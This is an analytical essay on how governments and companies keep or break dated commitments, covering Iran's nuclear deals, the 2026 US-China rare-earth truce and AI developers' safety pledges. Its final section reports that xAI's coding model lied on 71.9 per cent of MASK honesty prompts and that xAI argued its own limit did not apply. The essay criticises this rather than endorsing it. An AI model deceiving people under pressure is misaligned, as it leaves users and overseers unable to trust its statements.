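Iran made its intentions explicit by announcing these steps, letting the inspectors watch, and promising to reverse them if it received the economic benefits of the agreement. It also claimed a legal right to take them. Paragraph 26 of the JCPOA recorded Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", and paragraph 36 gave a party the same option after an unresolved complaint about another party's serious non-performance.

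Britain, France and Germany (the E3) rejected the 60-day ultimatum the day after Iran issued it. They regretted the American withdrawal but denied that it entitled Iran to break the limits. They also maintained that Iran had never properly started the complaint procedure. Iran said it had done so in letters sent since 2018.

The Europeans were also late. In January 2019 they founded a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without using American banks, but it did not complete its first transaction, a sale of medical goods, until March 2020. The delay was largely due to practical obstacles, since European governments could not order private companies to risk their American business, but it affected Iran in much the same way as a refusal would have.

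Iran's case was strongest at the beginning, when it exceeded the uranium cap by about one per cent and could export or dilute the surplus within weeks. Research on advanced centrifuges was harder to reverse, because engineers keep what they learn. The later steps were also no longer tied to the 60-day timetable. In January 2021, under a law passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran began enriching to 20 per cent. In February it ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the JCPOA, and in April, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 per cent, for which it had no convincing civilian need.

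### The dispute procedure and the snapback

A party to the JCPOA could take a complaint to a joint commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers then had another 15 days, during which an advisory board could also give an opinion, and the commission had a final five days to consider the board's opinion. After 35 days, the complaining party could go to the United Nations Security Council. The E3 started this process on 14 January 2020. Ten days later the European Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, who was coordinating it, announced that the parties had extended the deadline because they needed more time. They never concluded the process, and in July Iran filed its own complaint against the E3.

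The final penalty was snapback, the return of lifted United Nations sanctions under a procedure agreed in advance. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a participant in the JCPOA could notify the Council of significant non-performance, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block their return as they could have blocked new sanctions.

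The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the agreement. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, and almost nobody treated the sanctions as restored.

The E3, who had never left the JCPOA, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired on 18 October. According to the IAEA's figures for that May, Iran had about 45 times as much enriched uranium as the JCPOA allowed. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and Iran had since kept inspectors away from them. The E3 offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted the inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for inspections, but the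 E3 did not consider this enough.

On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. They argued that the E3 had not completed the JCPOA's dispute procedure and had broken the agreement by keeping missile and arms sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023. The second objection resembles the ruling in the Danube case that Hungary's own wrongful conduct barred it from ending the treaty. The E3 replied that they had started the dispute procedure in 2020 and had kept the sanctions because Iran was already violating the limits.

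The E3 had the better case on the wording of the resolution, which required only a notification from a participant and did not require the dispute procedure to be completed first. Iran's argument is more persuasive as a complaint about fairness, because the United States abandoned the bargain first and Iran received the penalty. But a procedure designed to work automatically leaves little room for judging who was more at fault, and the Council had accepted that in 2015.

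### The June 2026 memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil and gas exports, on 2 March, and the United States began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April, according to National Herald's *Iran’s navy chief signals action against US naval blockade*. Pakistan helped to arrange a ceasefire in April and then mediated the talks. On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of 14 paragraphs. These were its main steps, from the copy in Michigan Public's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026):

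| Who | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with their allies | End military operations, including in Lebanon | On signature |
| United States | Lift the naval blockade | Start at once, finish within 30 days |
| Iran | Use "best efforts" to arrange safe passage for commercial ships, free of charge for 60 days | Traffic to start at once and recover within 30 days |
| United States | Allow Iranian oil exports | At once, until sanctions end |
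| United States | Make frozen Iranian funds usable | On implementation, by procedures still to be agreed |
| Both | Iran to leave its nuclear programme as it was, the United States to add no sanctions or forces | Until the final deal |
| Both | Reach a final deal | Within 60 days, extendable by mutual consent |

The interim deal of 2013 required Iran to reduce its most dangerous stock in the first six months, but the memorandum put off almost every nuclear step until the final deal. Its early steps were about shipping and money, so the United States would have learned very little about Iran's nuclear intentions even from perfect performance in the first 60 days.

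### Inspections before or after a final deal

Within a week of signing, the two sides disagreed in public about when inspectors would return to Iran's enrichment sites. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said on 24 June that inspections would happen, whether in days or weeks, because both presidents had signed a text under which his agency would supervise the handling of Iran's nuclear material. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, answered that Iran would decide such questions only as part of a final agreement and after practical action to end sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*.

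Gharibabadi had the better reading of the memorandum. Paragraph 8 provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but the parties had yet to agree on the mechanism. Dilution was also to follow the same schedule as the lifting of sanctions, which was to be set out in the final deal. North Korea had similarly argued in the 1990s, with some textual support, that questions about its past plutonium belonged to a later stage.

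The absence of inspectors in July did not breach the memorandum, but Grossi had a stronger argument under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran was still a party to the treaty and owed the IAEA access to its nuclear material, whatever it had agreed with the United States.

### Who broke it first

People Daily's *Traffic resumes through Strait of Hormuz as US–Iran deal takes effect* (2026) reported that tankers passed through the strait on 18 June and that the United States said it had lifted its blockade. The United States had 30 days to lift the blockade and took one. On 22 June the US Treasury authorised purchases of Iranian oil.

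The American account of the collapse begins on 25 June, when, according to Trump, Iran fired at least four drones at ships in the strait. One hit the *Ever Lovely*, a Singapore-flagged cargo ship leaving along the coast of Oman, and damaged its bridge windows. American aircraft struck missile and drone stores and coastal radars the next day. According to The Indian Express's *Drone attack, US strikes, ceasefire in doubt* (2026), Vice-President JD Vance wrote that the United States had honoured the ceasefire and that Iran could "pick up the phone" if it disagreed about how to apply the memorandum.

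Iran's account begins earlier, with the United States violating the memorandum by opening a shipping lane outside Iranian management, according to The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires*. About half of the 42 vessels that passed through the strait on 25 June used a southern route that Iran had not approved, according to tracking data in Hürriyet Daily News' *US and Iran trade strikes, putting new strain on Mideast ceasefire* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry called the American strikes of 26 June a "blatant violation". Iran had also complained that Israel was still fighting the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah in Lebanon, and had announced that it was closing the strait again in response.

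Each side could cite the memorandum in its favor. It made Iran responsible for arranging safe passage, which Iran could read as authority to choose the route, but it didn't require ships to get Iran's permission. Even if the southern lane violated the memorandum, firing on a merchant ship is very hard to reconcile with best efforts for safe passage. Iran's complaint about Lebanon was stronger, because the first paragraph expressly covered both countries' allies and the fighting in Lebanon, but Israel had not signed the memorandum.

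The drone attack is the earliest clear breach in the strait. The American strikes went beyond withholding a benefit, since both countries had promised not to begin any military operation against each other. The strikes also made the original question harder to settle, because each government could now cite an attack on itself.

The negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July to discuss carrying out the memorandum, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). DW reported that three more commercial vessels came under attack on 7 July, including a Saudi oil tanker and a Qatari gas carrier. The Treasury cancelled its oil licence the same day, more than six weeks before its expiry. Buyers had until 17 July to wind down their contracts, according to Argus Media's *US revokes authorization to buy Iranian oil* (2026).

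An American official told AFP that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based" (carried by Gulf Times). Vance described it as an American promise to lift the blockade if Iran stopped shooting at ships. This fairly summarised the paragraph on the blockade, which tied shipping to and from Iran to the recovery of traffic in the strait. The paragraph on oil contained no such condition, so the United States was not simply applying the text when it cancelled the licence, though it could still defend the cancellation as a response to Iran's breach.

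The US Navy resumed the blockade on 14 July, Michigan Public reported in *The U.S. is back to blockading Iran as the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The 30 days for ending the blockade and restoring traffic would have run out on 17 July, so the parties had abandoned both steps before either was late.

### The deadline of 17 August

By the time the 60 days expired, Trump and Iran's leaders had described the deal as basically dead. Boxerman called the expiry largely symbolic in *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal*. American strikes had stopped in late July, but the blockade continued and Iran still controlled most movement through the strait.

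A Saudi outlet reported that day that the two governments had agreed to an extension. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, appeared to contradict this, saying the 60 days were irrelevant because the United States had violated the memorandum from the start and negotiations had never begun. His claim about negotiations could be consistent with the meetings in Doha, because the memorandum distinguished between talks on carrying it out and talks on the final deal. Talks on the final deal could start only once both sides had begun the early steps, and only while they kept carrying them out.

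An extension would also have preserved little. In November 2014 each side was receiving monthly benefits that it would lose if the interim deal lapsed. In August 2026 neither side had such benefits to lose, because Iran had no oil licence and the United States had not secured an open strait. Someone tracking only the deadline would have noticed the failure about six weeks after the shipping data showed it.

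### Where things stood in early December 2026

On 1 December Trump said the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", and that Iran had not done what it was supposed to do, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran* (2026). The same day Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened to stop other Gulf countries from exporting oil if the blockade continued. Qatar, one of the mediators, said messages were still passing between the parties. In November Gulf producers had exported about 80 per cent of their pre-war volume, and about two-thirds of the shipments had gone through the strait in American-protected convoys, IBTimes UK reported in *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*.

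Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, maintained in November that an American violation had made the memorandum void, but that its terms could still serve as a basis for a final deal. He described a plan in which the United States would end hostilities, lift the blockade and oil sanctions, and release Iranian funds on the first day. Iran would reopen the strait on the second, and nuclear talks would begin. He offered to shorten the plan from seven days to two hours, according to Al-Ahed News' *Araghchi*, a report from a Hezbollah outlet that is useful mainly as evidence of Iran's position. A shorter timetable did not address the main disagreement, because the United States would still have to move first. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock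 over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

Inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Before the attacks, the IAEA had calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

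The attacks explain why inspections stopped, but they explain less of the delay since then, because inspectors visited the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Grossi had also repeatedly said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites, according to Western governments quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026). Iran may be withholding access because it fears another attack, because it wants something in return, or because it has moved the uranium, which the IAEA could not rule out without entering the sites.

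## The US-China trade truce: slow rare-earth deliveries and new chip controls

In its trade truce with the United States, China promised to keep rare earths flowing to American buyers. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used mainly in strong magnets, and most of the world's supply comes from China. This is the most disputed promise in the truce, and it has no published quantity, so nobody can measure compliance as exactly as the IAEA could in 2016, when it reported that Iran was a tenth of a tonne over its heavy-water limit. The United States says that China has delivered too little, too slowly. China says that the United States broke the truce by adding new restrictions on Chinese technology.

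### What each government promised

On 30 October 2025, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend their newest export restrictions for one year, according to Caixin's *China-U.S. Rare Earth Truce Buys Time as Washington Hunts New Supply Chains* (2025). Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, notes that the truce replaced an arrangement that was about to expire. Without a new deal, tariffs would have risen back above 100 per cent.

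The other terms in this table come from FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), The Business Times' *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

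| Who | Undertaking | Date or quantity |
|---|---|---|
| China | Suspend the rare-earth controls it announced in October 2025 | To 10 November 2026, now to 10 January 2027 |
| China | Suspend its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | To 27 November 2026, now to 27 January 2027 |
| China | Issue export licences for rare earths more generously | None published |
| China | Buy American soybeans | 25 million tonnes a year |
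| United States | Lower its tariffs on Chinese goods | For the length of the truce |
| United States | Suspend a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese firms | One year |

China has kept the October 2025 controls suspended, but this has done little for the buyers with the worst shortages. The suspended controls covered five rare earths, including holmium and europium, and some foreign products made with Chinese material. Since April 2025, exporters have also needed case-by-case licences for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that this requirement remains in force. Kern (2026), in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*, therefore called the extended suspension "a cheap gift". Whether China is keeping its side of the truce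 depends mostly on how many licences its officials grant and how quickly.

The truce also differs from the North Korean and Iranian deals because the old restrictions return unless a government renews their suspension. Either side can therefore retaliate by letting a suspension expire. In the earlier deals, a party that let a date pass was withholding something the other side was waiting for.

The two governments agreed to the first renewal during Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026, but more than a month later neither had published a notice putting it into effect, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China’s Critical Minerals Off Switch Isn’t As Ironclad As Washington Thinks*. China announced its extension on 9 November, the day before the suspension expired, so the delay had not been a sign of collapse.

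### Why the truce matters for compute

Chipmakers depend on some of the metals covered by the deal. China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, and integrated circuits account for 73 per cent of American gallium use, according to US Geological Survey figures in Hindustan Times' *China's lead in critical minerals*. The International Energy Agency estimates that AI data centres may need up to a tenth of today's gallium supply by 2030. Chipmakers also use yttrium, which protects turbine blades in gas-fired power plants as well.

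American chip controls were part of the dispute before the truce. China banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States in December 2024, and many observers took this as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. When China widened its rare-earth controls in October 2025, Baskaran (2025) warned in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the new controls would restrict products with even trace Chinese content and put semiconductor supply chains at risk.

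Reva Goujon, a strategist at the research firm Rhodium Group, told Reuters in September 2026 that China had used rare earths very effectively to restrain the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency behind many of the American restrictions. If she is right, a delayed yttrium licence may be a response to a chip rule unrelated to yttrium.

### What China delivered

China's purchases have gone roughly to plan. In September 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said China was doing exactly what it had promised on soybeans, according to Fakti.bg. China had also pledged to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, and Greer said the paperwork was in place for about 150. In November a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737s, Boeing's biggest order from a Chinese airline since 2017, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US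 chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

Rare-earth deliveries have been slower. Reuters found in September that China's yttrium exports to the United States had risen during 2026 but were still about half their 2024 level. After two months with no shipments, China sent 27 tonnes in July, the second-highest monthly amount since January 2025. Some American companies had been waiting more than six months for licences, although others had recently received several at once.

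Magnet exports are closer to normal. According to Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026), China shipped an average of 479 tonnes a month to the United States in the first half of 2026, compared with 586 from 2022 to 2024. The Business Times reported shipments of 512 tonnes in August, 21 per cent less than in July. That implies about 650 tonnes in July, above the 2024 monthly average of 621.

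Lower exports could also mean that Americans were choosing to buy less from China. Realtid's *Trots avtal* cites a US-China Business Council survey of 134 American companies, in which 29 per cent had begun switching to suppliers outside China. But another 47 per cent were looking for alternatives and had not found any that worked. Prices also suggest that weak demand is not the main problem for yttrium. Kern cites a price of about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China, a gap that barely existed before the controls. Chinese sellers could make an enormous profit by exporting more, so something must be stopping them.

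In November 2026 the press also reported a much larger figure, a 75 per cent fall in rare-earth shipments. It comes from Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. They found that American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75 per cent below their level before the restrictions of April 2025, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). The figure therefore does not show that shipments fell by 75 per cent during the truce.

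It is also hard to reconcile with the magnet data unless it excludes magnets, in which case it is a poor measure of American supply. Even before the restrictions, the United States imported only trace amounts of dysprosium and terbium directly and got most of what it used in finished products, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths*.

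### Leverage, slow licensing or frightened suppliers

The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported before the September summit that China hoped to use more licences as leverage. If so, China was seeking new US concessions in return for something it had already promised, which would be defection. In November Trump said the United States would catch up with China on rare earths within ten months. A Chinese official who believed him would have had a reason to use this leverage before it disappeared. But Kern reports that the Australian company Lynas will not start producing yttrium until 2028.

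The monthly figures do not test this explanation well. Goujon expected China to release more material around the summit to weaken American complaints. Yttrium and magnet shipments were high in July, but magnet shipments fell in August. Someone who already believes China is using shipments as leverage can read the July increase as a goodwill gesture and the August drop as pressure.

Slow licensing is also a plausible explanation for the delays. On the Trivium podcast, the geographer Jessica DiCarlo argued that Beijing cannot simply switch mineral shipments on and off, because provinces, local officials and companies also affect what gets mined and shipped. The European Chamber of Commerce in China told Reuters that officials had streamlined the process but that its members still had trouble with it.

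But European and American buyers have had different results under the same Chinese licensing system. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* found that European imports had rebounded while American imports had never returned to their 2024 level. The contrast is imperfect, because Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) listed Germany with the United States and Japan among the most affected countries.

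China may have an innocent reason for treating American buyers differently. It still bans exports to American military users, so its officials have to find out where each shipment will end up. That is harder for yttrium, which goes into jet engines, than for a magnet in a household appliance. This might explain why yttrium shipments have recovered less than magnet shipments.

Fear among suppliers is the best documented of the three explanations, but it covers the shortest period. In early August 2026 China imposed sanctions on the Responsible Business Alliance, an American organisation that monitors supply chains. Three sources told Reuters that some Chinese suppliers were refusing to ship to the United States. A handful had stopped since the sanctions because they feared punishment for complying with a related audit programme. Others had stopped in recent months to stay out of the political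 dispute. One source described four cases in which suppliers feared that a buyer would resell to a banned user.

Third parties would be causing this friction, but the Chinese government helped create it and could reduce it by telling suppliers what they were allowed to do. The friction also cannot explain much of the shortfall in the first half of the year, before the sanctions.

Political control of licences best explains the overall pattern, and the main evidence comes from Japan. Reuters reported that yttrium exports to Japan had fallen by 98 per cent, and two sources said Japanese and Indian buyers were getting even fewer licences than Americans. A licensing office that was merely slow would be unlikely to produce such large differences between countries. But the evidence doesn't show whether China decided to withhold what it owed the United States or was responding to what it considered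 American breaches.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Customs data show only what left China. To find out why a shipment was late, an observer would need to know when the company applied for a licence, when officials decided, and whether the supplier then used it. The three explanations predict different results:

| Data | Slow licensing | Leverage | Frightened suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
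| Waiting times for similar civilian buyers in the United States and Europe | About the same | Longer for Americans | About the same |
| Timing of approvals | Follows the order of applications | Follows summits and American concessions | Follows the order of applications |
| Licences granted but not used | Few | Few | Many |
| Exports if China lifted its August sanctions but granted no more licences | No change | No change | Increase |

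China's commerce ministry has most of this information and little reason to publish it. But American buyers know how long they have been waiting, and often whether a supplier has refused an order. The US government could collect this information from them and publish totals by material and waiting time without naming any company. Those totals would be better evidence than complaints from anonymous officials, and the Chinese government could dispute particular figures.

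### The telecom regulator and the question of who was first

Before November, China complained mainly about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. Since December 2025 the FCC had restricted Chinese testing laboratories, drones, consumer routers, submarine cables, robotics equipment and power inverters. Beijing described its August sanctions as a response to these restrictions. A source briefed on one exchange told Reuters that when American officials raised rare earths in meetings, Chinese officials answered that the FCC had violated the truce.

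The published terms do not clearly support this claim. They mention tariffs, port fees and a particular export rule, but not a general freeze on telecom regulation. They also set no quantity of rare earths, which weakens the American complaint. Bloomberg reported that White House and trade staff thought China was not abiding by the American understanding of the agreement, and China likewise appeals to understandings between the two leaders. Each government may sincerely believe that the other broke a promise, even if the other never made it.

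The order of events also does not show which government breached the truce first, because the truce set no date for the licences. American rare-earth imports had been low since the previous spring, and the FCC measures began about a month after the truce took effect. If China had to increase deliveries immediately, it was already late when the FCC acted. But if it had a few months to process licences, the American restrictions came before it was late.

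### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS filed a new rule on advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule deals with remote access, through which Chinese companies that cannot import the best American accelerators can rent computing power from data centres abroad that have them.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (an official American measure of chip power) to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100s.

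The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

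The effect on China could be large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas data centres.

China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Greer answered that the rule only closed loopholes. He said it applied to 20 to 25 countries and allowed Chinese buyers to apply for licences. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) confirms that officials will review applications case by case. Greer said any retaliation would be disproportionate, but that some would not be unusual.

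The United States had promised to suspend its subsidiaries rule. The chip rule is a different measure, so it does not directly break that promise, but it is plainly a new restriction on Chinese companies, whatever Greer calls it. It broke the truce if the presidents agreed to stop adding export controls, but not if they agreed only to suspend the controls they named.

China did not immediately retaliate against the chip rule. It could have let its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports lapse, but on 24 November it extended the suspension by two months. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told the Straits Times that different American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted to do.

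Zhou attributed the rule to bureaucratic friction, which is hard to reconcile with the American account. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release, and Greer said the main economic officials were now aligned behind it. China may have found the charitable explanation convenient because Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027.

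The 90 days for existing data centres end on 17 February 2027, after both of China's suspensions expire, so China will have to decide whether to keep waiting without knowing how strictly the United States will enforce the rule.

### From a passing grade to a condition

In May 2026 Greer gave China a "passing grade" on critical minerals. Bloomberg reported that by July his staff thought China was falling short, but Trump and other senior officials were reluctant to press the issue. *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate* (Seth, 2026) reports that Greer told senators on 22 July that the minerals were arriving, but not in the amounts or at the pace he wanted. In early September an American official told Reuters about China's "lack of compliance".

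In September, the two governments chose a two-month extension. Greer said they had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions but shortened the term because of concerns about compliance. On 20 November, after the Shenzhen summit, he said a longer extension would depend largely on whether the United States received rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need". He also said Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests on licences, and he predicted that shipments would increase.

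American officials became more critical over the summer even though deliveries were not getting worse. Magnet shipments in both July and August were above the average for the first half of the year, and yttrium exports had resumed. The truce's approaching expiry date probably explains more of the change in tone than deliveries do, because it allowed the United States to threaten to withhold an extension. Greer's condition specifies no number, so the United States could use the same deliveries to justify either extending the truce or ending it.

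The United States was also behind on its promised tariff cuts. The two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the first accounts of the summit did not include a starting date. Greer said in November that the United States had made about half of its reductions and that China had not fully made its own. He expected both sides to finish by the end of the year.

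On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods. That tariff could cancel some of the relief China received under the truce, even if its legal basis were different. The Chinese commerce ministry called for a return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce expires.

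## AI developers' dated promises: missed, delayed and rewritten

The truce covers metals and chips that AI needs. The closest thing to a dated agreement on AI development itself is the set of pledges companies have made to governments and the public since 2023. These pledges show how AI developers treat deadlines, though under easier conditions than states face. North Korea could slow its own work when the oil came late, but a government that accepts a company's pledge usually owes nothing in return that it could withhold. Companies rarely face a penalty for missing a date. They can also rewrite their promises alone, whereas the United States needed Russia's written consent to change how it disposed of plutonium.

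At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. Six months later, three of the four had not yet let Britain's AI Safety Institute do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required them to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not do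 so for a model, they were not to develop or deploy it. They could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list of AI developers' safety policies. The table compares two editions of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one from within weeks of the deadline and one from December 2025.

| Signatories | Published by early 2025 | Published by December 2025 |
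|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | A framework | A framework |
| xAI | A draft | A framework |
| IBM | A summary of its existing practices | The same |
| Samsung | A framework for AI on its own devices | The same |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No framework | No framework |

Nine of the 16 companies therefore delivered on time or nearly so. Of the seven that had not published a full framework in early 2025, only xAI had done so by December, ten months after the deadline. Companies that missed the Seoul deadline usually did not deliver at all, whereas the chemical weapons states all finished eventually after missing their original deadline.

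Practical difficulty is a poor explanation for this. A framework is only a document, and nine companies of very different sizes wrote one. Some of the others may have thought that the promise hardly applied to them, because the Seoul text covered only "frontier" models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer whose models had fallen behind could argue that it had nothing to assess. But the text did not exempt such a developer from publishing, and a short statement that it had nothing to assess would have taken very little effort.

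Four more developers joined later. The UK government added new names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Of the late joiners, the chipmaker NVIDIA published its framework in time for METR to include it in a study that March, but the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax still had none in December.

A company could publish on time and still not deliver everything it had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not met every part of the commitment, including Meta, even though Meta had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

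The group campaigns for stricter rules and its grades depend on its own standards, but METR's more neutral *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also found gaps in the twelve policies published by December 2025. Only six contained all three of capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had none of the three, although the Seoul text allowed thresholds based on something other than capabilities.

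### xAI's draft and its second deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft on the day of the deadline. It used percentages as placeholders for most of its safety thresholds, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology. In the draft, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version "within three months", and expected the framework to apply only to future models that were not yet in development.

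That gave xAI a new deadline of 10 May 2025. Ten days after the first draft, xAI issued another version with the same three-month promise, so a lenient reading would put the deadline at 20 May. xAI published no new framework by either date. In July it released its new model, Grok 4, without the safety reports that its competitors usually published, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. A framework published on time might still not have covered Grok 4, depending on when xAI had begun developing the model.

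xAI published the finished framework on 20 August 2025, three months after its own deadline and six months after the Seoul one. It now had two firm limits. A model could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. The draft had already given 50 per cent as its example for MASK. The new version dropped the draft's proposed thresholds for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and promised more thresholds without giving a date.

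AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the missing thresholds the biggest difference between the two versions. That is a little unfair because the draft's figures were only examples, but the extra time did not produce a more demanding policy.

xAI's conduct after publication is stronger evidence of breach than the delay. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on MASK, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on The Midas Project's monitoring. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that losing control of a model is a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A monitor who stopped checking when the overdue document appeared would have recorded a late but completed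 milestone.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said this compute would be spread "over the next four years".

OpenAI based its pledge on the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips. OpenAI did not publish that figure or set yearly amounts. According to a source in Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team itself never learned how the company meant to count the 20 per cent. It could have been 20 per cent in each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the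 rest in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and therefore owed 20. If it had to deliver them at an even rate, it should have delivered a little over 4 units by the middle of May 2024. If it could leave most of them to the last year, 1 or 2 units would have been enough. A team that had received 1.5 units by then would have been far behind under the first schedule but on time under the second.

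By then the team no longer existed. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned on 17 May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, had announced his departure days earlier. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team into its wider research.

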